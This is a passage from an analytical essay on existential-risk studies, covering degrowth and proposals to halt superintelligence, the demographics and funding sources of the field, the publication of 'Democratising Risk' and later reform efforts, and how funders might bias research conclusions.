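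The best-known advocates of degrowth don't want to abolish industry. In *Less Is More* (2020), the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that rich countries should plan to use much less energy and material, because efficiency alone will not cut their use quickly enough while their economies grow. He would shrink industries such as arms and fast fashion, shorten working hours, expand public services and spread renewable energy quickly. Poor countries could still grow where people need more. In *Limits* (2019), the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis argues that societies should choose to limit themselves because they would live better and more freely, not because natural resources are about to run out.

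A country could adopt Hickel's degrowth policies and still invent vaccines, or ban superintelligence while its economy keeps growing. Even by Bostrom's definition, degrowth would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently ended technological progress, which neither Hickel nor Kallis proposes.

The most serious objection to restraint concerns poverty. The world produces about $24,000 worth of goods and services per person each year, adjusted for local prices, while the United States produces about $86,000. Sharing today's output equally would cut the American average by more than 70%. Hickel replies that people need particular goods rather than a particular income. He and Dylan Sullivan calculated in 2024 that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with about 30% of the energy and materials the world now uses. Achieving this would require an enormous change in what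 the world produces and who gets it.

Natural hazards are a weaker objection to restraint. A smaller economy could still afford some defence against asteroids, since the NASA mission that changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 cost only about $330 million. If the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 per year, delaying every defence by a century would add less than one in 8,700 to the total risk.

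Degrowth is harder to enforce, because a country that shrinks its economy while its rivals grow has less to spend on defence, and voters often remove governments when their incomes fall. Degrowth would also do little about the dangers Ord ranked highest. It would reduce emissions, but nuclear weapons would remain, and a small team could still engineer a virus.

### Calls to halt superintelligence

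When Cremer and Kemp published their paper in 2021, few prominent researchers were publicly asking governments to stop advanced AI development, but many do now. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty and suggest monitoring anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Hinton and Bengio.

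AI companies have also moved toward restraint. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

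It is therefore no longer fair to say that people who fear extinction dismiss restraint as impossible. But Cremer and Kemp also objected to the techno-utopian goal, and most of these proposals either assume that goal or leave it open. Limits that rise as safeguards improve are a way to build more powerful AI, and Soares's institute said in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, which counts only people now alive, even gives a reason to hurry, since many of them would die of old age during a long pause.

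For the next ten years, the difference between a pause and a permanent ban matters little, because both need the same treaty and the same inspections of data centres and chip factories. If AI came to do most of the world's research, either would also slow nearly every other technology.

The difference would matter once somebody proposed to lift the halt. The 2025 statement would give the public something like a veto, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp want. But if people used that veto to end technological progress permanently, a follower of Bostrom's 2002 definition would have to call their choice an existential disaster. Under Ord's definition, the choice would not be an existential disaster as long as later generations could lift the ban, for instance if parliaments had to renew it every twenty years. Torres, who wants a permanent ban, could reply that being able to lift it is a weakness,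 because one generation could let the ban lapse and no later one could undo the result.

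## Whether the field's members and funders tilt its conclusions

People who profit from a technology may be poor judges of whether to stop it. Several of the largest donors to AI-risk research were among the first investors in Anthropic, which builds AI. Cremer and Kemp complain more generally that billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's money and often advise it. They add that most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

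### Who works in the field

Nobody keeps a register of existential-risk researchers, so estimates of who they are come from surveys of effective altruists, databases of papers and the staff pages of research centres. The table compares the share of women in each source with the share in two disciplines the field recruits from.

| Group | Women | Weakness as a guide to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists who answered a 2024 survey | 26% | They chose to answer, and most are not researchers |
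| Authors of papers that mention existential or global catastrophic risk | About 25% | Software guessed gender from first names, and some papers mention the risk only in passing |
| The 25 authors with the most papers in a 2023 ranking | 4% | It ignores quality and most work published outside journals |
| Research staff at the Cambridge centre, 2023 | 18% | Only 28 people |
| Research staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2023 | 17% | Only 12 people, and the institute has closed |
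| Open Philanthropy's AI and biosecurity staff, 2023 | 9% | Only 11 people, who award grants and do not represent researchers |
| New doctorates in philosophy, United States | About 30% | |
| New doctorates in computer science, North America | A little over 20% | |

The field as a whole is about as male as philosophy and computer science, so much of the imbalance probably comes from them. But that doesn't explain why none of the ten most prolific authors Jehn and colleagues identified are women. They also found that about 85% of authors on food security after a catastrophe are men, while authors on pandemics and biotechnology are split almost evenly between men and women.

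The 2023 ranking is the weakest of these sources. When its compiler added up papers by institution, the University of Louisville came out as the fifth most productive existential-risk organisation, which hardly anyone in the field would accept.

Three-quarters of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 were white, down from nearly 89% in 2017. White people make up about 82% of the population of England and Wales and 58% of Americans, so effective altruists' racial makeup looks fairly typical of rich countries but very unrepresentative of humanity. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, most often Oxford. *EA Survey 2024* identifies London and the Bay Area as the movement's main hubs.

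Some of the survey results conflict with the critics' account. About 70% of respondents placed themselves on the political left, 7% called themselves libertarians and under 5% leaned right. Almost half were vegan or vegetarian, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists care only about humans and their successors. But the survey describes ordinary members, and a few donors and directors may have very different views and much more influence.

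Authors' disciplines are harder to measure because databases sort papers by subject, not by their authors' training. Among the most prolific or most cited authors, Bostrom and Ord are philosophers, Milan Ćirković is an astronomer, David Denkenberger is an engineer, and Baum trained in engineering and geography. None of the five is a historian, an anthropologist or a political scientist.

It is hard to predict from any of this which way the field's conclusions would lean. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated nearly every hazard as less serious than women and non-white men did. That suggests a field of mostly white men would play down the dangers of technology, but Bostrom and Ord are best known for stressing them. Their backgrounds may have more effect on which remedies they think of and whether they ask who would look after the babies in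 a refuge.

### Who pays

The 2021 version of "Democratising Risk" reported that Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $196 million to work on AI risk. The $14 million figure looks low, since the 2018 grant of £13.3 million alone was worth about $17 million, but it may include only money the institute had already received.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, spent mainly the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that the old name no longer suited an organisation that wanted to work with many donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation. Moskovitz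 and Tuna therefore still supplied roughly four-fifths of the money.

The next table uses estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants. The sums cover AI safety in general, not just existential risk, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link with an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic |
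| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises many donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its funder, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first investment round |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Early investor in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, who funds it, was an early investor in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
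| Others | $19 million | $30 million | |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025, and on these estimates its share will fall to 56% in 2026. The four funders linked to early Anthropic investors supplied about 86% in 2025.

These investments create a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that the donors favour the company. Tallinn's grant priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could reduce an AI company's value. A donor may also have invested in Anthropic because its founders promised to be careful. Even so, a researcher who concluded that Anthropic should close would be disagreeing with most of the likely funders, who had invested their own money in it.

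### Two fortunes

Depending on a few donors is risky even when they don't interfere. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. Beckstead led it, Balwit and Aschenbrenner worked for it, and MacAskill advised it. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many researchers lost grants they had been counting on. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

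Tyler Cowen asked why people who claimed to foresee threats to humanity's future had missed a threat to their own funding. This is a weak argument against their estimates of extinction risk, because spotting fraud at a private company takes different skills from estimating the danger of a pandemic. It is a better argument against the movement's governance. The movement prided itself on thinking about unlikely disasters, yet it had let one businessman become a major source of its money within a year, with little protection if he failed.

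Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 created a much larger fortune. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of future donations:

- **The company's Public Benefit Fund** holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $74 billion at the price on 23 November.
- **Employees** have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which would bring roughly $53 billion more in matching gifts from the company.
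- **The seven co-founders** say they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that nobody yet knows which causes they will choose. Singer hopes that much of the money will go to people in extreme poverty, but even a small share would transform existential-risk studies. If the founders kept their promise and gave a tenth of the $112 billion to the field over ten years, it would receive about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

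More donors would not necessarily make the field more independent. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving now invites people who want to give over $250,000 a year to join its funds. New donors who accept will rely on the judgement of the field's largest existing funder. Some effective altruists also worry that money from Anthropic's staff will go to technical safety research, which the company does, rather than to campaigns to slow AI down. Any organisation waiting for a gift of Anthropic shares also has a reason to hope that their price rises.

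### How "Democratising Risk" came to be published

The paper began as a draft by Torres and Kemp, which Cremer saw in December 2020. Cremer, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as CarlaZoeC, says she and Kemp parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and different content, and because Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book. She says they also expected effective altruists to dismiss a paper with Torres's name on it. She does not recall anyone forcing them to remove Torres.

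Cremer and Kemp published the 28th version of "Democratising Risk", after comments from more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen because they expected scepticism. In the post announcing it, they said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that some reviewers had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They also said that senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures might make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people had thanked them for writing what they would not have dared to publish themselves. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

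Several funders replied publicly in the same discussion. MacAskill apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to pay for more in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Beckstead wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any funding decision he made. A representative of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said it was also interested in funding critiques.

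Another commenter, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy and had attended private meetings of the movement's leaders, had looked for proof that funders punished critics and found none. The commenter pointed out that the foundation kept funding the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked. The commenter could find no grant from the foundation to the Cambridge centre, where Kemp worked, so there was no funding to withdraw. That is a reasonable reply to the charge of retaliation, but it raises a different concern, because the centre most associated with alternatives to the founding approach was apparently getting nothing from the field's largest donor. The records don't show whether the foundation had turned the centre down or the centre had never applied.

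Cremer agreed that her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested they would not punish criticism. She was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs believed the staff would, and acted on that belief. The two sides' accounts are therefore compatible, since a funder willing to pay for criticism can still discourage it if a head of department who has never asked the funder advises a young researcher to drop a paper.

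Outsiders can't check much of this. Cremer and Kemp left out the senior scholars' names to protect them, so nobody can hear the scholars' side. The funders' promises are also hard to verify, because rejected applicants usually can't tell why they were turned down. Cremer did write after publication that effective altruists had so far been kind to her.

### What became of Cremer's reforms

Cremer responded to the offers of money for criticism by circulating a list of proposals, *EA Structural Reforms*, among funders, with input from Kemp. She divided the proposals into measures she was fairly sure about and others that deserved more research, and regarded most of the proposals as standard protections for any large organisation. After a meeting with MacAskill, she sent him further steps for testing some of the ideas. He said he was busy and would pass them to his team, and by her account she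 never heard from anyone again.

Some reforms came after FTX collapsed. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) describe interviews with about 20 people in six countries about what the movement should change. They list what the project produced, including advice for charity boards, guidance on conflicts of interest for grantmakers and a resource for whistleblowers. Effective Ventures also introduced tighter financial controls and a whistleblowing policy, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki.

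| Proposal | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly adopted, through general guidance and Effective Ventures' policy |
| Report conflicts of interest when awarding grants | Guidance exists, but grantmakers can ignore it |
| Pay people to criticise the movement | Tried in 2022, in an essay contest with $100,000 in prizes |
| Let more people decide who gets grants | Tried on a modest scale |
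| Halve each institution's reliance on effective altruist money within five years | No sign of it in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving still provides most of the money |
| Make funding more transparent | Mixed, since Coefficient Giving no longer keeps all its grants in one central database |
| Create an independently run foundation to investigate and criticise effective altruism | Not adopted |

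The modest trials include "regranting", in which a funder gives each of many people a budget to award as they see fit. The FTX Future Fund did this in 2022. Cremer welcomed it but complained that, as far as she knew, the fund collected no data on how well regranting worked. Manifund, a small platform that gave about $6 million to AI safety in 2025, now uses regranting and publishes everything.

Coefficient Giving has become less transparent. In its early years, as Open Philanthropy, it published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, but it found that this "didn't scale well". Each of its funds now displays its own selection of grants. Fuller records would make it much easier to check whether critics get money, though there are good reasons for some privacy, for instance when a grant concerns dangerous biology.

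In general, effective altruist organisations have adopted measures against misconduct and mostly rejected those that would take decisions away from funders. The misconduct measures would probably have come after FTX anyway, so Cremer's list may have had little to do with them. There are also practical objections to taking decisions away from funders. One critic of democratic funding doubted that Moskovitz would give to a fund run by a vote of effective altruists, and pointed out that such voters would still be a small and unusual group. Giving them the vote would therefore do little to represent humanity, if that is the aim.

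### Selection, incentives and silence

Most existential-risk researchers and their funders agree that existential catastrophe would be extraordinarily bad. That agreement could have several explanations, and testing each one requires different evidence.

The field's conclusions may lean one way because like-minded people join it. Someone who already thinks extinction is uniquely bad is more likely to apply for a job preventing it, and employers are more likely to hire them. Researchers could test this by asking newcomers for their views and asking again a few years later. The history supports this explanation for the founders, since Bostrom wrote his 2002 and 2003 papers about a decade before Open Philanthropy existed. It is harder to tell with later recruits. Schubert and colleagues found that people devoted to reducing existential risk were far more likely than the public to find extinction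 uniquely bad, but some of them may have changed their minds after joining. If nobody hires people who disagree, the literature can become one-sided even when everyone writes honestly.

Incentives would work differently, by leading people to write what attracts funding. The best evidence would come from following the same researchers as their funding changed. The fall of FTX was a natural experiment because it took money from some researchers for reasons unrelated to their conclusions. If those who then moved to a different kind of funder changed their views on AI or longtermism, while similar researchers with stable funding did not, that would suggest money had influenced them.

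The known cases count against the simplest version of the claim that funding shapes the field's conclusions. Thorstad published his attack on the field's founding case while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, as did Cremer's employer. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI. But a foundation can more easily welcome a new estimate of a risk than an argument that it should have less power. Aschenbrenner's early work on economic growth disputed a common view in the movement and helped his career, but it shared the movement's aim of reducing existential risk, whereas Cremer and Kemp questioned who should set that aim.

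The field's main donors also don't determine everything that people study. In Jehn and colleagues' data, AI is the subject of the most papers on existential and global catastrophic risk, as one would expect from the grants. But climate change is a close second, although those donors spend comparatively little on it. Climate researchers have other sources of money, which suggests that more kinds of funder would make the field more varied.

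Self-censorship leaves the least evidence because the papers it prevents never appear. Researchers could look for it with anonymous surveys about abandoned drafts, or by comparing what people say anonymously with what they publish under their own names. The existing evidence is testimony, mainly from Cremer and Kemp and the people who thanked them. In January 2023, about ten effective altruists also published a long critique of the movement under a pseudonym, saying that critics feared for their funding. One opponent replied that it was "somewhat self-fulfilling" to publish anonymously and then treat this as evidence that critics need anonymity. He had a point, though the group may still have been afraid.

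A survey would also need a comparison with other academics. In 2024 the American free-speech group FIRE reported that 35% of the academics it surveyed had recently toned down their writing to avoid controversy. If a third of existential-risk researchers said the same, they would be no more timid than other academics.

### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has far better evidence on sponsors' influence. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 company-funded ones would.

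The companies' studies were mostly no worse than the others by the usual measures of quality. The bias probably enters earlier, when a company chooses a weak rival treatment for the comparison, or later, when it decides which results to publish. Funders of existential-risk research could have a similar effect by choosing the questions. If a foundation pays fifty people to make advanced AI safe and one person to study how to stop it, it will get good work on both, but readers will still conclude that making AI safe is the serious option.

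The size of the effect in medicine can't be carried over to existential-risk studies. A drug company earns money when a trial succeeds, while Moskovitz gains nothing obvious from a high estimate of the risk from pandemics. The comparison is closer for AI, where the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders will pay for research on products whose success makes them richer. Measuring the bias in medicine also took thousands of trials, and researchers could compare trials of the same drug, whereas estimates of the chance of extinction can't be checked against a known answer.

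The critics have interests too, though these don't refute their arguments any more than Moskovitz's money refutes Ord's. If funders took the pluralists' advice, pluralists would get more grants. Torres has a book and an institute to promote, and Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur, which have their own views about which harms matter. Cremer says, plausibly, that speaking to journalists about effective altruism was time-consuming, risky and no fun, but criticism has also made several people well known.

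A funder could learn more about whether its money tilts researchers' conclusions by awarding grants by lottery. It would reject the weakest applications as usual, then choose at random among the rest. Several science funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council, have awarded some grants this way. After five years, outsiders could compare the published views of the winners and losers, who would have started out equally strong and with the same range of opinions. The lottery would cost almost nothing, but the funder would have to publish the losers' names, with their consent.
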